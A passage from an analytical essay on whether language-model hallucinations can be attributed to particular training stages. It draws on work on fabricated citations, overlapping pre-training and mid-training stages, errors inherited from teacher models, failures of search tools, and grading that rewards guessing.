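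Part of the jump in fake citations may come from the model citing more often. The share of Tülu 3 8B's responses that cited anything rose from 21% to 62% with supervised fine-tuning. Naboulsi found no significant difference in the rise in fabrication between questions about obscure works and questions about well-known ones, despite having predicted that it would rise fastest for obscure works.

Developers who release their checkpoints make such tests possible but don't necessarily run them. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with public checkpoints from six stages. It compares the pre-training and mid-training versions on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. None of these benchmarks counts the false statements a model makes when it writes freely, so other researchers would have to measure how hallucination changes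 from stage to stage.

### Stages that overlap

Classification by stage also assumes that we can tell where one stage ends and the next begins. Developers define the stages differently even within one family of models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes adding a specialised mix of data during the last phase of pre-training. The report on the next version, *Olmo 3*, lists midtraining as a separate stage, with 100 billion tokens after up to 5.9 trillion in pre-training. A falsehood learned from this kind of data could therefore be classified under pre-training in one model and under midtraining in its successor.

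Instella-MoE also makes the boundary between pre-training and alignment unclear. Its pre-training corpus includes examples in the style of supervised fine-tuning, and its mid-training data includes instructions and reasoning. The developers trained three versions in mid-training, averaged their weights and extended the result to longer texts before calling the model "Base".

A base model whose pre-training data included question-and-answer examples may already have learned to answer questions without knowing the answers, a habit researchers usually attribute to supervised fine-tuning. Comparing it with the aligned model would show no change, so an investigator would attribute the guessing to pre-training. The model did learn to guess at that stage, but a developer could then search the web pages in the pre-training data when the cause is the question-and-answer examples.

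Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can also hide damage that a later step repaired. Instella-MoE's score on a school mathematics test fell from 77.1% to 62.8% when the developers trained it on longer texts. Further training, mainly on mathematics, code and reasoning, raised the score to 81.5%. Testing the model only before and after these two steps would show just a 4.4-point gain.

Training on text written by another model creates a different problem, because an error may have begun in that other model's training. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports higher hallucination rates in models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1, than in comparable models without it. Rates were also higher in smaller models fine-tuned on reasoning that R1 had written. The paper compares separately released models, so other differences in training could have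 contributed. But if the smaller models did learn this tendency from R1's text, it came from their own fine-tuning and, before that, from R1's reinforcement learning. If a developer had put the same text into a pre-training corpus, the tendency would have been classified under pre-training instead. For this reason, it helps to record which model wrote the training data as well as the stage at which the developer used it.

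Reinforcement learning also blurs the common distinction between pre-training, which stores facts, and alignment, which shapes how a model uses them, because it can do both. Atmakuru and Goyal showed that models can memorise false statements from their own rewarded reasoning, and that the models learned false facts they had retracted about as strongly as those they had not. Between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact. Rewarding a false fact also made the models less likely to abstain when asked about it later, by 7.23% on average.

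Tracing these errors is difficult because the model writes new training text throughout reinforcement learning, so there is no fixed corpus to search. According to *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), methods for tracing behaviour to training examples have mostly been validated in static settings and are largely untested in this kind of training. The paper's own test used a deliberately planted behaviour. At some checkpoints, a text's fluency could serve as a proxy for the behaviour, so a method might seem to have found the responsible text when it had only found fluent text.

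### When a tool supplies the falsehood

An agent can state a falsehood because one of its tools failed. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to judge whether cited works existed. When the search results got worse, the model failed to confirm some real works and became more likely to call them fabricated. It would make little sense to trace these false claims to the model's pre-training corpus.

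When a model repeats an error from a search result, "inference error" is a more accurate label than "pre-training error" or "alignment error", since the fault arises while the model is running. But that label also covers errors from random sampling and from misreading a good search result, which need different remedies. With a separate category for faulty tool output, a developer would know to repair the search before changing the model.

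The model may still be partly responsible, because the judge could have labeled a citation "unverifiable" when its search found nothing. Either a working search or a more cautious judge would have prevented the false verdict, so this is the same kind of case as the 40 wrong answers. Classification also depends on the definition of hallucination. If a search tool returns a false date and an agent repeats it accurately, the answer is consistent with its input, so Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination.

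### Why errors begin and why they persist

Kalai and colleagues instead ask why errors begin and why they persist. They attribute the beginning to the statistics of pre-training and the persistence to grading that rewards guessing. In the 100-question example, the errors began because the model lacked 40 facts, and they persisted because nothing taught it to abstain. The two explanations answer different questions, so both apply to all 40 errors and there is no need to divide the errors between them.

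This describes guesses about missing facts better than giving each stage a percentage does. It also accounts for the influence of benchmarks, which a list of training stages can leave out.

The division is less useful for errors that begin after pre-training. A model may forget a fact during fine-tuning, drop a correct answer when a user objects, or repeat a false search result. The argument about grading concerns the incentives of a whole field, so it doesn't explain why one particular wrong answer survived. But it is still useful to ask why an error began and why it survived, without tying each question to the stage that Kalai and colleagues assign it. If a model forgets a date, an investigator can ask which fine-tuning examples displaced it and why later training or testing didn't catch the loss.

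### What stage labels are good for

Stage labels are still useful for organising remedies. The survey by Zhang and colleagues arranges them from pre-training through fine-tuning and human feedback to inference, so a developer who can't retrain a model can go straight to the methods that don't require retraining. Lamba and colleagues, who call their stages an analytical abstraction, mark each remedy with the causes it addresses. Overlap between stages does little harm in a list of remedies because readers don't need to add up the entries.

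The labels also help a development team decide who should act, since one group may choose the corpus while others write fine-tuning examples, design rewards or maintain the search tool. If the corpus group and the alignment group could each prevent the same 40 errors, it is useful to tell both, as long as whoever plans the work knows that the two counts refer to the same errors.

The choice between them then depends on the benefits and drawbacks of each change. Supplying the facts would give 100 right answers, while teaching abstention would give 60 right answers and 40 responses of "I don't know". But teaching abstention could also help with gaps that nobody has noticed yet. In practice, Gekhman and colleagues found that a model trained to abstain also declines some questions it could have answered correctly.

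Even arbitrary boundaries can help investigators decide which stages to inspect. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues divided the training of a toxic-comment classifier into ten stages and scored each one to find which had made the model rely on mentions of race, gender or religion. When they retrained the model without the three highest-scoring stages, it relied on such mentions less. They describe the method as a tool for auditing and diagnosis, with high scores marking the stages worth inspecting. But a team shouldn't use a 20–20 split to decide which group was at fault, because an equally defensible convention would have given 40–0.
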